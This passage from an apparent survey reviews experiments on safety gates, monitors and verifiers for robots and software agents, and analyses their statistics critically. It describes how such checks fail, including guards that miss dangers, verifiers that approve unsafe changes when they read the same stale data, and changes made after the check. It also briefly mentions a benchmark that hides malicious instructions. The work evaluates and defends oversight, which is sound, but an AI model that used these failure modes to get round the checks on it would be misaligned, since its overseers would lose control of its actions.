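| Before further training | 41.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| After further training | 44.0% | 13.8% | 42.2% |
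| After further training, with the gate | 46.0% | 9.8% | 44.2% |

The last two rows are averages over five training runs, and the last column is calculated by subtraction. Further training raised both success and collisions because the robot became more persistent. Episodes that used to end early when the robot lost the person now continued, and some ended in a collision.

One comparison of the same episodes before and after this training comes close to the pattern in the 1,000-task example. Normal endings, in which the robot neither lost the person nor hit anything, went from 785 to 784, while collisions rose by a third, from 149 to 200. A normal ending is easier to achieve than a success, so this is not quite the same as a steady success rate. But a developer who counted only normal endings would have missed the rise in collisions. The rise is unlikely to be chance, since 99 episodes ended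 in a collision only after training and 48 only before.

When the researchers doubled the penalty for collisions in training, the success rate stayed the same, but the collision rate rose by another 7 percentage points, a relative increase of about half.

If these results are weighted afterwards, with a collision counting as 10 and any other failure as 1, the average harm per 100 episodes is 158 before the further training, 180 after it, and 142 with the gate added. The further training therefore raised weighted failure by 14 percent while also raising the success rate, and the gate then cut weighted failure by 21 percent. Anyone who considers a collision more than about twice as bad as losing the person should prefer the robot without the further training to the trained robot without the gate. Adding the gate to the trained robot is an improvement as long as a collision is more than about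 half as bad as losing the person.

### Slowing down at the right moment

The gate in this experiment is a small network that estimates whether a collision is coming. It uses 84 numbers, including the positions of people in the camera image, how clearly the right person stands out from the next candidate, and the robot's planned movement. If its collision score reaches a threshold, the gate cuts forward speed to a quarter and sideways speed to 60 percent, but leaves turning and backing away unchanged. Otherwise, the robot moves as planned. The correction is fixed, and no verifier examines the action.

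The gate fires on only 1.6 percent of steps, but those steps are spread over 31 percent of episodes. The robot keeps facing the person while it slows, and it speeds up again when the score drops, which may be why caution did not lower its success rate.

A slower robot might hit fewer people whenever it slowed down, so Lyu and colleagues also tested slowdowns that ignored the current risk:

| Slowdown | Steps affected | Success | Collision |
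|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| Slight and constant | 100% | 43.4% | 13.7% |
| At random moments | 1.6% | 44.0% | 13.7% |
| Triggered by the gate's score from 37 steps earlier | 0.8% | 43.7% | 14.0% |
| Triggered by the gate's current score | 1.6% | 46.0% | 9.8% |

Only the gate with the current score made a difference. A much stronger constant slowdown did cut collisions to 6.0 percent, but success fell to 6.5 percent, so the robot was safer mainly because it rarely completed its task. A rule that fired as often as the gate but used only distance reduced collisions by 0.7 points, which could be chance.

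The result with the delayed score matters for slower checks because a 37-step delay is about as long as the smaller EVE model took to check a single step. The robot's controller issues ten commands a second, so that delay lasts 3.7 seconds. A risk score that arrived that late would be useless for following someone through a crowd. The gate's network takes about 0.05 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 0.15 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

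The reduction in collisions is well established within this simulator. Repeated tests of one unchanged robot differed by up to 1.4 points in collisions and 2.7 in success, so the researchers ran the gated and ungated robots at the same time, alongside pairs of identical robots. The gate lowered collisions by 3.8 points, while identical robots differed by 0.3 points.

The gain in success is less certain. On 281 episodes not used to train the gate, collisions fell by 4.1 points but success barely changed (interval −2.4 to +2.6 points). Collisions stayed lower across a range of thresholds, but success and collisions improved together only at the chosen threshold.

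The benefit did not extend to the experiment's other two settings. When the robot had only one person to follow, the gate never fired. When the instructions were ambiguous, a version of the gate tuned for that setting first appeared to cut collisions by 0.6 points, but the effect disappeared when the researchers ran both robots at the same time.

### Corrections that spoil good runs

A correction can also break a plan that would have worked. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this with pairs of robot policies in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. Each pair has an ordinary policy that handles most situations and a specialist that starts from the same network but gets extra training on situations in which the robot is likely to fail.

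The criticality world model is a small network that scores a situation by how likely the robot is to fail in it. Its scores put situations in order of risk but are not calibrated probabilities. In the tests below, the gate scores the scene once, before the robot moves. The specialist runs if the score is above a threshold, and the ordinary policy runs otherwise. The failure rates were:

| Test | Ordinary policy | Specialist alone | Gated pair |
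|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 1.87% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin (simulated pair of arms) | 14.40% | 16.30% | 13.30% |
| Physical arm | 11.15% | 6.05% | 3.72% |

In both simulated tests, using the specialist everywhere was worse than not using it at all. In RoboTwin, the gate gave the specialist 124 of 1,000 episodes. The specialist completed 19 that the ordinary policy had failed and failed 8 that the ordinary policy had completed, so the gate prevented 11 failures overall. In the other 876 episodes, the totals imply that the specialist would have failed 30 more times than the ordinary policy, which would have outweighed that gain.

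These gains are small. A split as uneven as 19 to 8 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. On LIBERO, the gated pair had about 28 fewer failures than the ordinary policy in 6,000 runs. Some of that improvement may come from having any second policy to switch to, because a gate paired with a policy trained on randomly chosen extra data reached 1.68 percent. The difference between 1.68 and 1.40 percent could be due to chance.

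A gate adds nothing if the correction is better everywhere. Validation runs favoured a threshold of zero in one part of LIBERO and in a separate simulated test where forces push on a robot arm, so the specialist handled everything in both. In the push test, failures still fell from 5.84 to 2.08 percent.

The gate's threshold can matter as much as the training. A simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps failed 3.58 times per 10,000 runs with its ordinary policy alone, and 2.43 times when a gate could hand control to a specialist policy. Lowering the threshold, so that the same specialist took over more often, reduced the rate to 1.47. Failures in this test include falls, hard knocks, getting stuck and running out of time, all counted equally.

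#### When a new plan replaces the old one

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, tested a gate on replanning with simulated robot arms. A fast learned policy proposes an action, and a planner then searches imagined futures for something better. The search can go wrong because it favours plans whose results the model overestimates. The gate accepts the new plan only if

predicted gain > 2 × s

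where s is the standard deviation of the predicted return when the model imagines the policy's own actions several times. If the policy's actions have a predicted return of 10 and s is 1, the new plan needs a predicted return above 12.

The researchers restored 1,800 saved moments from the simulator and continued each for 50 steps in three ways: with the policy alone, with every new plan accepted, and with the gate. Compared with the policy alone, the results were:

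| | Every plan accepted | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rescued, out of 1,054 | 25 | 44 |
| Successes spoiled, out of 746 | 31 | 13 |
| Net change in successes | −6 | +31 |

Accepting every plan did slightly more harm than good. The gate more than halved the number of spoiled runs and also rescued more failing runs, perhaps because a bad replacement plan can undo an earlier good one. It still rescued only about 4 percent of the failing runs.

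The gate's score only weakly predicts whether a given plan will turn out better than the policy's action. In a separate sample of 9,000 decisions, the new plan turned out better 33 percent of the time. This rate rose from 24 percent for the plans with the lowest scores to 42 percent for those with the highest, so even the highest-scoring plans usually did no better than the policy's action. The gate accepted 47 percent of all plans.

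This score measures expected gain, so it would not stop a plan that is both better at the task and more dangerous. If the household robot were rewarded only for delivering a knife quickly, a plan to carry it blade first could easily pass. The test also counts spoiled successes without recording whether anything broke, so it is evidence that ungated correction can cause failures, but not of how harmful those failures are.

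The gate saves no computation, because the planner has to finish its search before the gate can reject the result. Tran and Yu use the gate only during training, to keep bad plans out of the experience the robot learns from. The trained robot runs without the planner or the gate. On three precision tasks, robots trained with the gate succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for robots trained with every plan accepted.

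### Scoring, routing and filtering in a laboratory

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for simulated laboratory robots, with several parts that can work separately. A language model translates written safety rules into small programs called monitors. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a monitor that runs whenever the robot pours, transfers or mixes something, and blocks the action if it would mix the two.

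The layer also contains an action filter, which keeps the arm inside its workspace, away from the limits of its joints and below 80 percent of its top speed. A separate risk scorer adds up four signals:

risk score = 0.25 × speed + 0.25 × proximity + 0.30 × chemical hazard + 0.20 × uncertainty

The researchers set these weights by hand. Because the formula adds the signals instead of multiplying probability by consequence, it can rank actions oddly. If each signal runs from 0 to 1, moving a beaker of water at full speed close to an obstacle scores higher (0.50) than slowly pouring a very dangerous acid in a clear space (0.30).

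In a pouring test designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the researchers ran each version of the system for 30 episodes. The robot succeeded in 10 percent of episodes with no safety layer, 10 percent with risk scoring alone, 30 percent with the action filter alone, and 40 percent with the full system. Rule violations fell from 2.8 per episode with no safety layer to 0.9 with the filter alone and 0.6 with the full system.

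Risk scoring did not raise success because the system mainly records the scores for later analysis. The filter, a lightweight check that runs on every action and needs no gate, raised success more than any other single part. It uses no information about what is in the beaker or how bad a spill would be. The samples are small enough that an improvement from 3 successes to 9 could be chance, though one from 3 to 12 is unlikely to be.

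In this system, routing means choosing which monitors apply to an action. Yang and colleagues credit routing with much of the safety benefit, but the pouring test does not isolate its effect. A separate test measured how well the whole chain of translation, routing and checking handled 70 scripted dangers. Monitors built by simple text matching caught 34, those from the trained language model caught 41, and those from perfectly translated rules caught 54. No type of monitor existed for the other 16, which included a reaction that gives off heat.

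The paper's most prominent safety figure is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 percent. This figure compares two ways of translating the rules, both used with monitors, so it does not measure the effect of adding a safety layer. On 14 laboratory tasks, adding the layer raised success slightly or moderately, for example from 33 to 47 percent for heating a liquid. It changed fewer than 0.5 percent of the robot's actions. But the layer counted the violations in those tasks, so there is no count for the robot without it.

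### Missions given up under a risk limit

Some gates can only let a plan run or stop it, so with a stricter limit the robot completes fewer missions. Iqbal and Kumar (2026) measured this loss in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, using simulated robots with weakened motors, extra weight or slippery feet. In each mission, the robot can take a short route over several hazards, a mixed route with one hazard, or a long easy detour. It can also decline the mission, which is a safe stop.

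The researchers call a route infeasible if the damaged robot's measured chance of completing it is below 70 percent. They then set a limit on how often the planner may choose such a route, as a share of all missions offered, and calibrated each planner to meet it. They compared a plain policy, which learns which route to prefer, with a planner that predicts the robot's chance of success on each kind of terrain and multiplies these chances along the route. The tests used the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1, with these shares of missions declined:

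| Limit on infeasible routes | Go2, plain policy | Go2, predicted success | H1, plain policy | H1, predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 31.8% | 7.7% | 56.6% | 36.4% |
| 2% | 60.7% | 11.7% | 81.8% | 59.9% |

The plain policy declines more missions because it has no second choice. In the paper's illustration, it prefers the mixed route with a score of 0.62, which is too low for a stricter limit, so the robot stays where it is. The other planner predicts a 97 percent chance of success on the detour and 84 percent on the mixed route, so it can switch to the detour when the limit tightens. The household robot could likewise carry the hot soup the long way round a playing child instead of refusing to carry it.

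The plain policy declined more missions than the planner with predicted success, but it chose infeasible routes more often on the missions it accepted. Under the 5 percent limit, it chose an infeasible route in 3.5 percent of all Go2 missions, or 5.1 percent of those it accepted. The planner with predicted success did so in 2.8 percent of all missions, or 3.0 percent of those it accepted. On the H1, the plain policy chose an infeasible route in 10.4 percent of accepted missions, compared with 6.4 percent for the planner with predicted success. Like CORA's limit, the 5 percent limit applies to a rate that includes declined missions, which makes the difference between the planners look smaller.

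Better training can close part of the gap. When the researchers penalised infeasible choices during training, the best version of the policy declined only 8.2 percent of Go2 missions under the 5 percent limit. But the best penalty size changed with the limit, so the developer would need a different policy for each limit. Iqbal and Kumar point out that a policy could instead take the limit as an input, but they did not test this.

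The experiment also suggests a way to estimate the probability of failure without causing many failures. Each damaged robot first made two short trial runs on fairly easy ground, and a model trained on other damaged robots used these runs to predict how the robot would cope with the hazards. For the Go2, the predictions ranked hazardous terrain as well as trying every hazard four times did (both had an AUC of 0.87). The two trial runs caused an average of 0.05 falls per robot, while testing every hazard caused 17.5. A household robot might similarly learn about its grip on knives by handling spoons, if its grip on spoons is closely enough related to its grip on knives.

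### Whether the results concern severity

None of the five experiments measures how severe the harm was:

| Experiment | What the gate or risk score measures | What the results count |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Risk of a collision | Successes and collisions |
| He and colleagues | Risk of failing the task | Failed tasks |
| Tran and Yu | Expected gain from a new plan | Successes rescued and spoiled |
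| Yang and colleagues | Speed, proximity, chemical hazard and uncertainty | Successes and broken rules |
| Iqbal and Kumar | Chance of completing a route | Infeasible routes and declined missions |

Two of them count events that could hurt someone or damage something (collisions and broken safety rules). The other three count task failures or poor choices, most of which might be harmless. The laboratory system labels each rule by severity, but its results count all broken rules equally.

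Only the laboratory risk score includes anything like the consequence of an error, and it triggered very little. Therefore, none of these experiments tests the main claim for risk gates, that routing actions by probability times consequence prevents more harm than routing by probability alone. Support for that claim comes from the arithmetic of expected harm and simulations of software agents such as CASEL.

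Severity should not be difficult to measure in a simulator. The test with the four-legged robot already counts contacts above 80 newtons as failures, so the simulator computes the force of each impact. For the person-following robot, measuring the force or speed of collisions would help show whether the gate also makes the remaining ones gentler. The gate fires when the robot is close to the person, at a median distance of 0.86 metres compared with 1.54 metres at other times, and slows the robot down. That could reduce the force of the remaining collisions, but the gate might also miss the fastest ones.

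### From simulation to hardware

Gates in simulation often use information that a real robot would have to work out for itself. The LIBERO and RoboTwin gates take the exact state of the scene from the simulator. The laboratory monitors have a record of the substance, volume and temperature in every container, whereas a real robot may have to handle an unlabelled beaker.

In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, the simulator supplied each person's outline and identity. When they used an ordinary person detector instead and retrained the gate, the reduction in collisions shrank from about 4 points to about 1. They consider the smaller effect unresolved, because a wrongly configured gate that hardly ever fired appeared to achieve the same reduction. Most of the benefit may therefore depend on near-perfect perception. The effect also varied with the geometry used to detect collisions, ranging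 from 0.7 to 2.2 points under three alternatives to the standard setting.

The route-planning results are also simplified. Iqbal and Kumar recorded the robots on single stretches of terrain and combined the outcomes into routes, so no robot walked a whole route. On a full route, a robot might stumble off the stairs and reach the next obstacle in a worse position than any it started from in the recordings.

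Only He and colleagues report results from a physical robot, an arm that puts a banana on a plate. They ran the ordinary policy and the specialist on the same 50 scenes, then used the outcome of the policy the gate would have chosen for each scene. This is a reasonable estimate of how a gated robot would perform, since the gate chooses only once, at the start, but they did not test the robot with the gate running. The gate found the banana and the plate by colour, which would not work in an ordinary kitchen.

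The researchers chose harder scenes than usual and corrected for this by weighting the results by how common each scene would be. The resulting failure rates are not risk-weighted, because the weights do not account for harm. The weighting also reduces the precision of the 50 trials to about that of 12 equally weighted ones. The 95 percent interval is 1.3 to 6.6 percent for the gated pair and 6.2 to 16.7 percent for the ordinary policy.

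Most of that improvement came from the specialist. The gate selected it for 42 of the 50 scenes. Using the ordinary policy for the other eight lowered the estimated failure rate by 2.3 points, with an interval from 0 to 7.0. The physical trials are therefore better evidence for the extra training than for the gate.

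## Experiments with gates on software agents

Software agents allow cleaner tests of gates than robots do, because researchers can copy and restore the state an agent works in. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight policies for approving changes to a live database, starting each policy from an identical copy of the database. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) reset a whole group of linked services after each trial repair, so a repair that made things worse could not affect the next trial.

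Paired comparisons are also easier with software agents. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues saved 5,760 proposed actions and ran every check on the same set. This works for testing single decisions, but a test of the whole task has to run live because the agent may propose something new after a check rejects an action.

Benchmarks can also label the tools that change data. In τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests, changing a booking counts as a write and looking one up does not, so a program can count rule violations among writes alone. The label does not show whether a write can be undone, so researchers have to record that separately.

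### A guard that changed three runs in 45

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) took 40 desktop tasks that an agent could already complete and made 45 tasks from them by adding something to each that the agent had to leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds history from other sites. Deleting everything reaches the goal but destroys records the user wanted to keep. A program checks separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it left the protected files, settings and permissions intact.

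The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran with and without a guard. The guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, examined every proposed action together with the instruction and the current screen. If it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try twice more before the run ended. The percentages fit one run per task:

| | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached safely | 62.2% (28 runs) | 62.2% (28 runs) |
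| Goal reached unsafely | 37.8% (17 runs) | 33.3% (15 runs) |
| Stopped by the guard | – | 4.4% (2 runs) |

Whether the guard helped depends on the measure. With it, the plain success rate fell from 100 to 95.6 percent, safe success did not change, and unsafe completions fell by 4.4 points.

Unsafe completions fell by only two runs. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had been safe without it. Even if the guard had no effect, two chance changes in unsafe completions would be in the same direction half the time. Without the guard, 17 of 45 runs ended in unsafe completions, a rate with a 95 percent interval of about 25 to 52 percent.

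The guard probably did so little because it failed to recognise the dangers. On 324 separate human-labelled actions, it was right 79.9 percent of the time. On the 58 from the modified tasks, it was right only half the time, while a guard that allowed everything would have scored 53 percent. Without the guard, the agent did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something. That kind of damage is often hard to undo, but the benchmark counts every unsafe completion equally.

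### Whether a violation counts as a failure

A check can raise or lower the success rate, depending on how the benchmark scores violations. Blocking a violation cannot lower the rate if the run would have failed anyway, and cannot raise it if the run would have passed.

In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, many policy violations already count as task failures because the scorer examines the final database. For example, an agent that cancels a booking against the airline's policy fails the task. The agent gets no warning, because the cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78 percent of the failures of GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, left the database wrong without any error message.

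Four rules read the database before an agent writes to it and block the write if it would break the policy. These rules are called gates, although each one works as a fast verifier. With the rules, success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 runs, and from 30.8 to 43.1 percent in a repeat with 750 runs. In one task, the user gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the rules handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The cancellation rule checks the booking record, so the user's false information doesn't affect its result.

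The rules were not equally useful. Reddy and colleagues audited five candidates, including one that they left out of the final set:

| Rule | Writes blocked | Correctly blocked | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage charges must be right | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | +6 |
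| Passenger count cannot change | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The last column is apparently in percentage points. The passenger-count rule blocked nine real violations and nothing else, yet the success rate was slightly higher without it. The agent may have failed those tasks without the rule too. In another task, the agent was repeatedly blocked and failed all five attempts. Such a block replaces a forbidden change with a harmless failure, but both lower the success rate equally. A developer who kept only the rules that raised success would therefore let real violations through.

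The baggage rule has a different fault. Of its 42 blocks, 40 stopped a change that is part of the correct solution. The effects of removing rules are small enough to be noise. Removing the cancellation rule also lowered the score by only 2 points, which fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that this rule produced almost all of the 12-point gain.

#### Rules compiled from a policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, use a language model to turn a company's written policy into such rules, and a program then checks whether each rule can work. The check matters because a faulty rule can disable the agent. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. The program repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for airline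 tasks and 13 percent for retail tasks because of structural faults.

The researchers ran an agent based on Gemma-4-26B with and without the finished rules, and counted violations using a separate set of rules written by hand. The table sets their results beside those from the desktop tasks:

| | Success, no check | Success, check | Safe success, no check | Safe success, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
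| Desktop tasks (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan) | 100% | 95.6% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Airline tasks (Yu and colleagues) | 39.2% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Retail tasks (Yu and colleagues) | 52.4% | 50.2% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

On the airline tasks, both plain success and safe success rose, although the rise in plain success could be chance (interval −1.2 to +18.0 points). On the retail tasks, the rules reduced successes from 239 to 229 out of 456 runs but raised safe successes from 187 to 218.

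Most of the retail runs that succeeded while breaking a rule made a second change after the customer had said yes only once. A scorer that checks only the final database can miss this violation, because the database can be correct even if the agent never asked. Whether this is a violation depends on how one reads the policy. If one yes covers all the changes the agent has announced, the gain in safe success on retail tasks shrinks from 6.8 to 0.7 points. The airline gain holds under either reading.

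With the rules, the share of writes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent on airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on retail tasks. The airline agent's safe successes rose from 81 to 119 in 250 runs, even though its writes fell from 353 to 116, so it did not lower its violation rate simply by giving up on tasks.

Rules can also obstruct ordinary work. Yu and colleagues tested similar rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Without an attack, the rules lowered task success by 5 to 76 points across four groups of tasks. In a banking task, for example, a rule against paying unknown accounts blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker's account number would appear in the same place, so the rule could not distinguish the two.

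### Better routing or more escalation

A gate can also look safer just because it passes more decisions to people. Dai and colleagues tested for this on Train Ticket, a railway-booking system of 41 linked services. They injected faults such as lost network packets, and an automated policy chose to carry out one of 12 repairs, escalate to an engineer, wait for more evidence or do nothing.

The main safety measure is the false remediation rate (FRR), how often the policy carries out a repair that fails or makes the incident worse. It appears to be a share of all decisions. If so, escalating an incident automatically lowers it.

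Before a repair runs, a filter estimates how widely it would disturb other services, how likely a rollback is to work, and how much the predictions of five outcome models differ. The filter rejects any repair that fails one of the three limits, however good its other scores. In the paper's example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70 percent chance of success. The restart scores 0.70 for disturbance and 0.25 for reversibility, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache.

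Removing the filter raised the FRR from 0.112 to 0.201 and lowered the success rate from 78.6 to 73.1 percent. It also reduced the share of decisions escalated to engineers from 36.5 to 3.8 percent. Since the success rate includes incidents that engineers solved after an escalation, some of the filter's apparent benefit may come from the engineers.

The researchers therefore adjusted five methods to escalate about 34 percent of decisions each:

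| Method | Success | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with separate risk limits | 78.4% | 0.114 |
| Trained with one limit on false repairs | 77.1% | 0.138 |
| Full method with a fixed escalation threshold | 76.8% | 0.141 |
| Trained with one combined cost | 76.6% | 0.145 |
| Trained without a safety limit | 76.2% | 0.148 |

When the methods escalate equally often, the differences between them must come from which incidents they escalate and which repairs they choose. Under this condition, the full method's FRR is 17 to 23 percent lower than the others'. In the earlier comparison, it was 44 percent lower than that of the version without the filter, so extra escalation may account for a good part of that gap. However, the equal-escalation test left out the version without the filter, so it does not measure the filter's own contribution.

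The false repair rate (FRR) also exceeded its limit. The measured FRR was 0.112 with a target of 0.10, and 0.078 with a target of 0.05. The gate escalates less when engineers are busy. Its escalation rate was 27.8 percent at half the maximum workload and 2.8 percent at 80 percent of it. This saves engineers' attention, but their workload doesn't make a dangerous repair any safer.

This filter comes closer to a risk gate than those in the robot experiments because it accounts for the consequences of a repair as well as the chance of error. The FRR does not measure those consequences, since a harmless failed repair counts as much as one that spreads the outage. A repair also counts as successful if the service recovers within 60 seconds, so the results could include temporary fixes like those common in Incident-Arena. The researchers did not test a filter based on uncertainty alone, so they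 did not measure the benefit of accounting for consequences.

### Verifiers that read the same faulty data

Zheng and colleagues studied the point at which an agent is about to make a change, such as restarting a job or altering who has access to a system. When every proposal ran, 44.2 percent of tasks ended in an unsafe execution, meaning that a required condition no longer held or the change had already been made. The researchers then calibrated a controller that could consult a second model, read another data source, use a rule built into the target system, or defer to a person. They set three limits on unsafe executions per task:

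| Limit | Unsafe executions | Completed safely without a person | Deferred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

The controller met the two stricter limits only by handing almost everything over to a person. It had eight kinds of task to calibrate on, too few to show that a more permissive policy would stay below 2 percent. The study also assumes that a person always decides safely, which Anthropic's test with paid reviewers gives reason to doubt.

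As with CORA, the limit is a share of all tasks, including those the agent never carried out. Among tasks that the agent either completed safely or executed unsafely, about 5 percent were unsafe at the 5 percent limit. Unsafe executions exceeded the limit for some kinds of fault missing from the calibration data, reaching 16 and 26 percent of tasks for two of these.

#### A second model or a second source

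Two verifiers are of little use if both read the same wrong record. To measure this, the researchers had two verifiers vote on unsafe proposals, with both having to approve. They varied whether the verifiers used the same model and whether they read the same data source. The share of unsafe proposals approved was:

| | Same source | One independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
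| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Giving two verifiers different sources reduced wrong approvals by about 40 percentage points, and giving them different models reduced them by about 11. Suppose a manager has withdrawn approval for a database change, but both verifiers read an old copy in which the approval still stands. When the shared data was out of date like this, two different models approved 81.7 percent of unsafe proposals, compared with 7.3 percent when one of them read an independent source. When every source was degraded, even different models with different sources approved 41.4 percent.

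The confidence gate in this study let every proposal run, so the share of unsafe executions stayed at 44.2 percent, the same as with no gate. This result is expected when the main fault is old data, because an outdated record can look as clear as a current one.

Giving the agent better data did not remove the need for a gate either. Of 192 unsafe proposals, 69.8 percent were still unsafe after the agent saw the independent source and could revise its plan. The models were small, with 4 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond better. An independent source also helps only if the verifier can interpret it. On questions about financial tables, one small verifier rejected every answer, and the other did no better with the correct table than with a corrupted one.

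#### Changes after the check

Correct data can go out of date between the check and the action. In 36 of the 216 episodes of the live database test, another program changed a record after the last check. Every policy that relied only on earlier checks by models then made the same 12 unsafe changes.

A rule that the database evaluates in the same transaction as the write leaves no gap between the check and the write. When the rule covered the whole safety condition, it allowed no unsafe changes in 216 episodes, and the agent completed 81.0 percent of tasks safely, compared with 79.2 percent with no check. A rule that covered only part of the condition let nine unsafe changes through when records changed late. For a condition that a database can evaluate in full, the researchers found no benefit from adding model-based checks.

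### A confidence gate whose loss shows in the success rate

In some tasks, the success rate does reveal what a gate contributes. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, built a system called AnyS1 to make agents cheaper. A small model handles choices among known options, such as where to look next for an object, and a confidence gate sends the choice to a large model if the small one is unsure. The researchers tested it on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), customer service (SOPBench) and online shopping (WebShop):

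| Who makes the choices | ALFWorld success | SOPBench success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 96.3% | 83.2% | 66.9 |
| Small model, with the gate | 95.5% | 84.3% | 68.1 |
| Small model only | 40.3% | 84.3% | 66.3 |

Removing the gate cut ALFWorld success from 95.5 to 40.3 percent of the 134 tasks. These tasks involve long searches, in which the agent may never recover from one wrong choice. On SOPBench, the gate already left 98 percent of choices to the small model, so removing it changed almost nothing.

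Li and colleagues also checked that the gate chose well when to use the large model, and didn't just use it more often. The comparison at equal escalation rates has the same purpose. In ALFWorld, the gate left half of the choices to the small model, which agreed with the large model on 92.4 percent of them. The two models would have agreed on 68.2 percent of a random half.

Success rate was a good measure here because wrong choices mattered mainly because they made the task fail. ALFWorld does not record harm during a task, so a dangerous choice that still let the agent finish would not lower the success rate.

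### What carries over to robots

The effect of the scoring rule should carry over fully to robots, since it is arithmetic. If a robot's checker examines only where the cup ends up, a gate that prevents burns on the way may leave the success rate unchanged or lower it. The equal-escalation comparison also needs no change, so a household robot that consults its owner on a third of its actions should be compared with another that does so equally often.

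The danger of shared data probably carries over too. If two vision-language models check the same blurred photograph, a second camera or a touch sensor would probably help more than a third model, provided the added sensor does not fail under the same conditions. The size of the benefit is unknown, because Zheng and colleagues measured it only for records with faults they had designed.

Other results depend on knowing the state exactly. The cancellation rule made no mistakes in 161 blocks because the fare and the time of booking are entries in a database. A robot has to estimate whether a pan is hot or a hand is close. In the person-following experiment, most of the gate's benefit disappeared when the robot had to detect people itself.

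A database can lock a record while it checks a condition and writes the change, so that nothing else alters the record in between. A kitchen robot has no full equivalent, because a toddler can move while the robot is lowering a pan. The robot has to keep checking as it moves, quickly enough to stop its arm in time, and some movements are hard to stop safely once they have begun.

A software agent can often try a repair in a copy of the system or roll it back afterwards, so Dai and colleagues' filter can let many repairs run without anyone's approval. A robot with the same limits on reversibility would have to escalate more often, because it can undo fewer of its mistakes.
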